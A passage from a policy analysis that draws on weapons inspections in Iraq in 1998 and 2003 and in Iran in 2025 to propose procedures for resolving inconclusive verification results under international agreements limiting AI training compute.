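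But the report contained almost nothing new to Washington. On 13 December, two days before the report, President Clinton issued the order that began a 72-hour countdown, because Butler had already told American officials what he would write. Broder and Crossette (1998), in *With Advance Word on U.N. Report, Clinton Set Strikes in Motion*, described the report as largely a formality. Officials told them that Clinton made his final decision hours after receiving it. The Irish Times' *Butler denies his UN report on Iraq served US war aims* gives a different sequence, in which the White House was telling congressional leaders about the attack almost four hours before Butler finished writing. Removing Saddam Hussein had also been official American policy since 31 October, according to the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation into the later war.

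The attack therefore fits the threshold model badly. The American estimate had hardly moved, but the report fulfilled a condition that the two governments had announced in public, and they would have lost credibility by ignoring it. A certifier should worry when a state promises to attack after a particular result, because the inspectors then know that their choice of words may start a war.

The people who write a verdict may also come under pressure. The Irish Times reported that American officials knew Butler's wording in advance and had tried to influence it "at the margins", and that he had visited the American mission four times the day before he finished. Russia's ambassador accused him of writing to suit Washington's war plans. Butler replied that the report "danced to no one's tune" and was based on the work of UNSCOM's experts. His complaints about Iraq were specific and matched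 the weekly reports he had been sending for a month, so the charge that he invented them looks weak. A senior American official denied that Washington had done anything to toughen the report's conclusions, but other governments could not check that denial, and Russia and China called for Butler's removal.

American officials said they attacked so quickly to catch Iraqi forces before they dispersed and to prevent Annan, Russia or France from stepping in with another deal. In the model, the rival attacks because nobody can clear up the result in time, but in 1998 the attackers had an interest in stopping anyone from clearing it up.

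### Spies among the inspectors

In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to gather intelligence on Saddam Hussein's security services, and that this had helped it choose targets in December. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, Washington admitted that it had installed equipment to intercept coded Iraqi radio traffic, but said UNSCOM had asked for it. American agencies gave UNSCOM what was relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. They argued that Iraq was to blame, because the same organizations guarded both the weapons and the regime.

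In March, Gellman (1999) reported that American agencies had also placed agents and listening equipment in UN teams for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, technicians hid antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. By then Butler had announced that he would not seek another term.

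The December target list included presidential palaces, security forces and the Republican Guard. It did not include suspected chemical and biological production plants, which Cohen said the planners had avoided to spare civilians. An Iraqi official could reasonably conclude from that list that inspections had made the regime easier to hit.

A state may obstruct inspectors even when it has no active weapons program. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq blocked the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, adds that Iraq's leaders felt trapped because both further confessions and further denials would have kept the sanctions in place. Iraq had obstructed the inspectors and lied in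 earlier years, but in 1998 it belonged with the innocent hosts in the inconclusive column.

The strikes also ended the inspections. UNSCOM withdrew its staff on 16 December and never worked in Iraq again. Nearly four years passed before other inspectors arrived. A rival considering an attack after an unclear verdict should weigh the loss of all later verdicts.

### Iraq, 2003

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. Its inspections began on 27 November 2002, after the Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm.

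Blix (2003), in *The Security Council, 27 January 2003*, told the Council that Iraq had given inspectors prompt access but had offered little evidence about its old weapons. For example, Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document showed 13,000. The missing 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. He called two earlier UN reports on such gaps "professionally justified", and noted that they neither claimed nor ruled out that weapons remained. But newspapers instead quoted his remark that Iraq seemed not to have genuinely accepted disarmament, "not even today". The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Seems Unwilling to Give Up Weapons, U.N. Inspector Says* described his report as support for Washington's case.

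On 14 February Blix was more careful. After more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites, his teams had found no banned weapons apart from a few empty chemical warheads. Much was still unaccounted for, but Blix warned about the missing chemical agent: "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist" (Blix 2003, *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*). Some intelligence tips had led inspectors to sites that held nothing illegal. He also disputed American analysts' reading of satellite images of a munitions depot. They thought the images showed Iraq clearing the depot before an inspection, but Blix thought the movements could just as easily have been routine.

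On 7 March he told the Council that the remaining work would "not take years, nor weeks, but months" (PBS 2003). Some members replied that Iraq had disarmed only as far as the threat of force had compelled it to, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. The invasion began on 19 March (Agnew 2007, *Iraqi Weapons Inspections*).

Blix's reports became more favorable to Iraq as the attack drew nearer. If they had caused it, we would expect the opposite. His January report helped governments that wanted war argue for it publicly, but there is little sign that it made them more suspicious, since Blix noted in February that many intelligence agencies were already convinced that banned weapons existed. Coe and Vaynman report that the American assessment of 2002 rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden its programs so well in the past that analysts did not expect to find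 direct evidence.

With that assumption, inspections can hardly reassure anyone. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80% chance that a host has banned weapons and that inspectors would find them only 10% of the time. If they find nothing, its estimate falls to 78%. Even if it thought they would find weapons 70% of the time, its estimate would fall only to 55%, still above a threshold of 30%. More time for Blix would have helped only if Washington had believed that his teams were likely to find whatever was there.

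One of Blix's findings was clear. The Council had limited Iraq's missiles to a range of 150 kilometers, and Iraq had tested one type, the Al Samoud 2, to 183 kilometers. A panel of experts unanimously concluded that Iraq could not keep it, and Iraq began destroying the missiles on 1 March. This clear fail concerned a small violation and led to a specific correction. The questions about chemical and biological weapons remained unresolved because Iraq could not easily prove that it had poured material into the ground twelve years earlier.

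### Iran, June 2025

On 31 May 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, sent the agency's 35-member Board of Governors a long report on Iran. On 12 June the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, the treaty that lets inspectors check its nuclear material. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined the attack later that month.

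The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) shows how one document can mix different findings. The Board found non-compliance because Iran had failed since 2019 to explain uranium traces at undeclared places. On whether Iran had diverted material to weapons, it found that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It also recorded that Grossi could give no assurance that the program was exclusively peaceful. As with Iraq in 1998, the failing verdict was about cooperation, and the result on weapons was inconclusive.

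Most of the unexplained traces came from a secret program that Iran ran until the early 2000s. The more current worry was Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium, which no other state without nuclear weapons was producing. But the agency had been reporting on that stock for years. In its May report, the agency also noted that it had no credible indications of an ongoing undeclared program like the old one, and the Board's resolution did not repeat this. The resolution did support talks between Iran and the United States, and it put off deciding when to report Iran to the Security Council.

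Israel could not have prepared such a campaign overnight, even though the timing makes the vote look like a trigger. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said after it began that he had ordered the preparations in November 2024 and had first meant to strike in April 2025. At most, the vote affected the choice of day and gave Israel an official finding to cite. The Board had passed five earlier resolutions since June 2020 calling on Iran to cooperate, and no campaign against Iran's nuclear sites followed any of them in the same way, so an unclear verdict is not enough to cause an attack.

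Israel began its strikes on 13 June, the day the agency's inspectors were due to visit an enrichment plant that Iran had just declared at Esfahan (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). A rival that attacked because of uncertainty would have had a reason to wait for that visit. Israel's decision makes more sense if it already considered the program intolerable, or feared that it would lose its chance to strike.

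Grossi told CNN a few days into the war that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. Iran's foreign ministry replied that this came too late. The criticism has some force, because the Board's resolution gave readers little hint that the inspectors lacked such proof. But Grossi had little control over what the Board quoted, and he had good reason to report that Iran was not answering his questions. Iranian officials also accused the agency of passing secrets to Israel, though these accusations are much less well documented than the American use of UNSCOM, and they came from a government under attack.

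Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after the strikes. It later let inspectors return to undamaged sites such as the Bushehr reactor, but not to the bombed ones. The two sides agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran formally ended that agreement in November after the Board passed another critical resolution. By then the agency did not know exactly where the Esfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Davenport thinks Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, probably survived. The attack may have delayed an Iranian bomb, but it made it harder for outsiders to tell how close Iran was to one.

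### Where AI would differ

In all three cases the attackers were much stronger than their target, which had no nuclear weapons. A rival that bombed American or Chinese data centers would lose far more. If it lost 80 units in the model instead of 30, the threshold for attacking would be 80%, and even a fail, which leaves the rival at 75%, would not justify an attack. The rival would lose less from covert sabotage. If it lost only 10 units and the sabotage worked half the time, sabotage would be worthwhile above 20%, so an inconclusive result would easily justify it. An unclear verdict about a nuclear-armed host is therefore more likely to lead to a cyberattack than to an air raid, at least at first.

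A pass does not show what the host will do afterwards. In the model, the rival puts the chance that the host is cheating at 2.9% after a pass. If a compliant host has a 3% chance of starting to cheat each month, and nobody would notice before the next report, that estimate exceeds 30% after about 11 months. With a 10% chance each month, it exceeds 30% after about three. Rapid progress in AI could raise the monthly chance to 10% by making a short burst of cheating more valuable. It would also leave less time to settle an unclear result. Blix asked for months, and a rival might not wait that long if it thought the host was about to pull ahead.

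An attack works only if the attacker knows what to hit, and even then the host could have copies of its model weights elsewhere. If an attack has only a 50% chance of stopping the project, the threshold for attacking doubles from 30% to 60%, and an inconclusive result no longer triggers one. A certifier therefore has a reason to be careful with details. An "inconclusive" verdict without details worries the rival but doesn't reveal where to strike. If the certifier names the one data center with an unexplained gap in its log, that could raise an attack's chance of success and bring the threshold back down to 30%.

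Inconclusive results would also be more common, because much AI work is spread over many sites and looks like civilian computing. Inspections would have to be intrusive, and honest hosts would refuse parts of them more often. A rival should therefore treat a refusal as weaker evidence that the host is hiding something.

Iraq argued about its missiles, but everyone knew that the limit was 150 kilometers. Proposed caps on AI training runs differ by a factor of a thousand, and the claims that matter most to a rival have no agreed measure. A certifier might therefore know exactly what the host did and still be unable to give a verdict. Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ operations, and a host completes two runs of 6 × 10²⁵, using the first model to produce training data for the second. The host says it made two permitted runs, but the rival adds them together and counts one illegal run. More visits to the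 data center would not settle the dispute, because both sides already agree on the facts.

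## How can an unclear result be settled before a state acts on it?

Waiting usually beats attacking on a guess, provided that the wait ends in an answer. In the earlier model, an attack costs the rival 30 units and a violator that finishes its project costs it 100. A rival that waits while the certifier investigates loses 100 if the host is a violator and finishes in the meantime. It loses 30 if the certifier exposes the violator in time and the rival then attacks, and nothing if the host is compliant. With p for the probability of a violation and q for the chance that a violator finishes before the investigation does, waiting is better when

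p[100q + 30(1 − q)] < 30

After an inconclusive result, which puts p at 43%, the rival should wait unless q is above 57%. After a fail, which puts p at 75%, it should still wait if q is below 14%. Both thresholds assume that the investigation finds the truth and that an attack would work as well after the investigation as before it.

### A mismatch comes without a label

The investigation may not find the cause, a difficulty Cankaya calls the attribution problem. A record may not match its hash because of covert evasion, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or checking software that mishandled an unusual case. False alarms will soon destroy the agreement if the verifier treats every bug as a violation, but cheating becomes attractive if it accepts every excuse.

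Cankaya borrows from cryptography the rule that cheating is deterred when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a host gains 40 units from a violation and loses 60 if caught, and that the certifier detects 90% of violations. The expected loss is 54, which is enough to deter cheating. If the host can pass off a third of the detected cases as malfunctions, the expected loss falls to 36, which is less than the gain, so cheating is no longer deterred.

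He proposes testing the system before anyone relies on it, so that both sides know its typical false alarms and where they come from. The parties would also agree in advance on escalating levels of disclosure and investigation, ending with a finding of either technical error or malice. He does not specify the procedure, and asks readers what it could borrow from chemical, biological and nuclear verification.

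Memory errors are an unlikely explanation for an unclear result. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found up to one or up to thirty such errors per billion hours of a device's operation, depending on the study. If each chip counts as one device, 100,000 chips running for six months would produce at most about 13 errors, and a small random sample would rarely include one. Software is a more likely cause. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, or the host may have failed to record the random seed that a model used.

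Other gaps will never be explained, because the broken part is gone or nobody remembers what happened. The certifier can still close the case if it can show that the gap was too small to matter. The parties could set an allowance for total unexplained chip time across all sites, such as half the cap on a training run. At a site with 100,000 chips, the eleven-day gap could hide at most 38% of the cap, which is within the allowance. A second gap of the same size would raise the total to 76% and exceed it.

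### From a narrow check to a detailed report

In the agreement described in the War on the Rocks article, the secretariat goes straight from a discrepancy to managed access. Staged disclosure adds less demanding steps in between and releases more information only if a narrower check fails or is unclear. Baker and colleagues outline a similar sequence, from requests for clarification to focused investigation to more intrusive methods, but they set no deadlines. The table sketches a version for the reference case, with illustrative time limits.

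| Stage | Who decides to start it | Time limit | What comes out, and who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow check | Nobody; it happens every six months | Routine | A pass, or a question to the host alone |
| Repeat test | Certifier | 2 days | Result to the host alone |
| Wider sample | Certifier, up to an agreed number of records | 5 days | Result to the host alone |
| Equipment inspection | Certifier; host and certifier pick the parts together | 7 days | Cause of the fault, if any, to the host alone |
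| Managed access to the site | Certifier, unless a large majority of a council objects | 9 days | Notice of a visit, without its location, to all recipients |
| Detailed report | Council | 10 days | Facts on this one question to the rival and other named states; a verdict to everyone |

A repeat test on a different machine should rule out random faults. A rounding problem will probably appear only on some types of machine, while a false record should fail on all of them. But repetition also gives a violator another chance to pass. At the error rates used earlier (90% detection, 5% false alarms) and with a prior of 20%, a host that fails once and then passes still has a 32% chance of being a violator. Passing a third test would lower this to about 5%, if the errors are independent.

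A wider sample shows whether the problem is confined to one site. It also gives a more precise result, since 30,000 clean samples would limit false records to 0.01%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000. Baker and colleagues note that the cost of a focused investigation gives the host a reason to keep careful records. Cankaya wants optical parts that can be swapped while the system runs, so that either side can take one to a laboratory at short notice. If the logger has one of the faults found in earlier testing, the case closes as a technical error, but a logger in perfect order would count against the host.

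The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* provides a detailed precedent for managed access. It requires inspectors to start with the least intrusive procedures they find acceptable. The host may let them pick a set number of buildings at random instead of opening all of them, or limit the analysis of samples to whether banned chemicals are present. Both measures would suit a data center. The host may also log off its computers and shroud them, which protects a chemical company's secrets but would hide what an AI inspector needs to examine. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern by other means.

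The certifier could withhold some details even at the last stage. In a challenge inspection, the report summarizes the findings, and the detailed evidence goes into an appendix that stays with the inspectors' organization. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, whose technical body would pass everything it receives or generates to both governments without filtering. This removes the worry that the body is hiding something, but it would have nothing left to release in stages.

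### Masks that uncover one number at a time

*Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to release part of a secret record without replacing the record. A punched card stores a warhead's radiation signature as 12 gamma-ray counts, one for each band of energy. A machine reads the card, displays the card's hash so that the host can't swap the card later, measures the warhead for two or three minutes and shows only a pass or a fail.

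A mask is a cover with holes cut in it, laid over the card so that inspectors can read some positions and not others. The four examples reveal progressively more:

- one covers the whole card;
- another shows that every count is below a very high limit, and reveals the last binary digit of each;
- another shows much lower limits for eight of the twelve bands;
- the last reveals one count in full.

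The last mask shows a count that helps with attribution. Most of the count comes from a calibration source attached to the detector, so both sides know roughly what it should be. A count far from that value would suggest that someone had hidden radioactive material nearby to confuse the instrument. If the parties later want to reveal more, they can cut a new mask without changing the card or its hash.

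A data center could keep a digital equivalent. The host would commit to separate figures for each site and day, such as energy used and chips in operation, and later reveal only those the parties had agreed on. For the eleven-day gap, it might reveal only that the site's energy use stayed below what idle chips would use. That would clear the host without disclosing how many chips it has. Each figure would need random padding, like the punched card's, or a rival could hash every plausible number until one matched.

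The parties would have to agree on the list of masks beforehand. A rival that could choose each mask after seeing the result of the last one could gradually work out a secret, as it could by moving a threshold. A mask also can't show that the underlying record is true. Glaser and colleagues address this by checking the card against a real warhead, perhaps one the inspector picks from a missile. A certifier would need something similar, such as a training run of known size that it measures with its own meters.

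### Clarification on paper and in practice

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that doubts another's compliance can ask that state to explain, and it has 10 days to answer. If the request goes through the executive council, the council forwards it within 24 hours, and the 10 days start when the other state receives it. A dissatisfied state can ask again, and the council can have a group of experts write a factual report. If doubts remain 60 days after the request reached the council, the requesting state can ask for a special session of all member states. At any point it may instead request a challenge inspection.

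States have used the first step, with poor results. In October 2021, 45 of them sent Russia four questions about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Meier and Kelle (2021) call this the least confrontational approach, since the states presented the poisoning as a possible failure to enforce the ban at home. TASS's *Russia presents response on Navalny case to 45 countries' request* reports that, according to Russia's envoy, the reply came two days early. The United Kingdom (2021) complained that it "made no attempt to answer the four questions". Russia also sent questions to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, which answered on time. The Russian Federation (2021) dismissed their answers as "bereft of substance".

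Both sides met the deadline, but neither was satisfied. By then, 24 years after the convention took effect, no state had requested a challenge inspection. A time limit can force a reply but can't make it useful, and no neutral party ruled on whether these answers were adequate. A certifier could judge such answers about AI, because it would often have data to check them against.

The 1996 test-ban treaty allows only 48 hours for a clarification, but no state has been able to invoke the procedure because the treaty is not in force. The draft AI treaty gives the questioned state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. Its drafters set a shorter deadline than the Chemical Weapons Convention's because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

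The three treaties also differ over who can stop an inspection. A chemical challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. The test-ban treaty requires 30 of 51 council members to approve an inspection. The draft AI treaty requires consensus on a council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. For a certifier that has to reassure two rivals, the chemical rule is a much safer model than the other two.

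### Rules for reading a result

In the earlier example, a late report alone raised the rival's estimate of the chance of a violation to 44%. The certifier can prevent this by publishing every report two weeks after the inspection ends, whether or not it needed the time. Two weeks is long enough for the repeat test, the wider sample and the equipment inspection, so recipients would not learn which hosts had needed a second look. However, every pass would be two weeks older when it arrives. If a compliant host has a 3% chance of starting to cheat each month, the delay would raise the rival's estimate after a pass from 2.9% to 4.3%. At 10% a month, the estimate would be 7.6%.

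If a case is still open after two weeks, the certifier should use one of two agreed phrases, "open, and the host has met every deadline" or "open, and the host has missed a deadline". Otherwise, recipients would have to guess whether the delay was the host's fault.

Certificates should also expire, ideally before the chance that the host has started cheating reaches the rival's threshold for acting. In the earlier model, the chance reaches that threshold after about 11 months at the slower rate and three months at the faster one. But the rival could treat the expiry date as a date to attack. The parties could agree to treat a host with an expired certificate as uninspected rather than guilty, and to extend the certificate once if the host has met its deadlines.

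Chemical weapons inspectors show the host a draft of their final report within 20 days of the inspection, and their organization decides whether to remove material the host calls confidential. A certifier could also show the host a draft and give it three days to correct errors. This would be less risky than warning a suspect usually is, because a host that has already committed to its records can't alter them, and deleting one would count as a failed challenge. The rival should not see the draft, since advance knowledge of UN inspector Richard Butler's conclusions in 1998 helped the United States prepare its strikes on Iraq.

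Different people should find the facts and decide whether a state is in breach. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors report what they found and how far the host cooperated. The Executive Council then decides whether the host broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. The IAEA's Board likewise voted on Iran after its inspectors had reported. An AI certifier should still say whether the claim holds, so that the rival isn't left to judge the facts alone. But the AI agreement's council should decide whether two training runs of 6 × 10²⁵ operations count as one, because that is a question about the agreement.

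Agreeing on consequences beforehand gives the council options between doing nothing and going to war. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for ambiguous results, so that a state can't build up a large violation from several small, doubtful ones. In the deterrence example, a penalty of 20 units for the cases that the host explains away would raise its expected loss from 36 to 42, and the host would no longer gain by cheating. Innocent hosts would sometimes face the penalty too, so it should be tolerable, such as extra sensors or more frequent sampling.

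### Can a host run out the clock?

The stages after the narrow check take 33 days in total. A violator with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, before the certifier finished its report. With 300,000 chips, the run would take less than ten days. Doing the repeat test, the wider sample and the equipment inspection at the same time would save a week, which isn't enough to finish before the faster run.

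For extreme cases, Baker and colleagues mention a stronger measure, a precautionary pause in which the host turns off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. At the $2 per chip-hour they assume elsewhere, keeping 100,000 chips idle for 33 days would cost about $158 million. A host might reasonably ask the other parties to pay if it turned out to be innocent. Alternatively, it could keep serving customers if it let the certifier check every chip at the site instead of a sample. Neither the pause nor the full check would stop a run at an undeclared site.

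Missed deadlines should move the case to the next stage automatically, because a host can otherwise use up time. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a host can dispute the boundary of the site for days, though it has to grant access within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), an American guide for companies, puts the longest possible inspection at 192 hours, or eight days.

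The draft AI treaty requires access within 24 hours and allows officials to search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. But someone could send a one-terabyte model over a single fast network link in 80 seconds, so the certifier would need to monitor network traffic as well as the exits. Private ownership can also delay access, because Bureau of Industry and Security rules require inspectors to have the facility owner's consent or a criminal warrant. States would have to write the treaty's deadlines into their own laws before the first dispute.

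### False alarms and pretexts

Cankaya expects a verifier to screen millions of workloads a day. At two million a day, an error rate of one in a million would produce about 730 mismatches a year, too many to send inspectors after each one, so the early stages have to remove nearly all of them.

The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If a certifier checked 40 data centers every month with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would have 24 false alarms a year, more than the limit. Repeating the test after each alarm would cut this to about one if the errors were independent, but would help less if the same errors tended to recur. A host could also deliberately cause harmless anomalies early in the year to use up the inspections it feared later. Inspections that turn out to be the host's fault should therefore not count toward the limit.

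A rival may also want an unclear result. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that requests an inspection must explain the basis for its suspicion, and the council can make it pay for an abusive request. The requesting state can propose an observer. The host may refuse the observer, but the refusal goes into the report. According to the American guide, the convention's confidentiality rules do not bind the observer. An AI agreement should bind observers to its confidentiality rules.

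*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further and tries to regulate the attack itself. It allows sabotage and military strikes to stop the development of superintelligence, normally after sanctions and other measures. The attacker must publicly name its targets and state when it will stop, and it may not seek territory or regime change. These rules would make strikes like those on Iraq harder to justify.

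But the attacker judges for itself whether its evidence is credible, and it can skip the other measures in an emergency. The draft also presumes that any unauthorized development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a run slightly over its cap of 10²⁴ operations might be grounds for an attack. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so an American or Chinese attacker could probably veto a finding against itself. The drafters concede that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

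A staged procedure can't prevent that either, but it can discourage it. A state that attacks on day 12 of a 33-day investigation has to explain to its allies why it could not wait another three weeks. If the support it lost were worth 15 units to it, its threshold for attacking would rise from 30% to 45%, just above the 43% that an inconclusive result produces.
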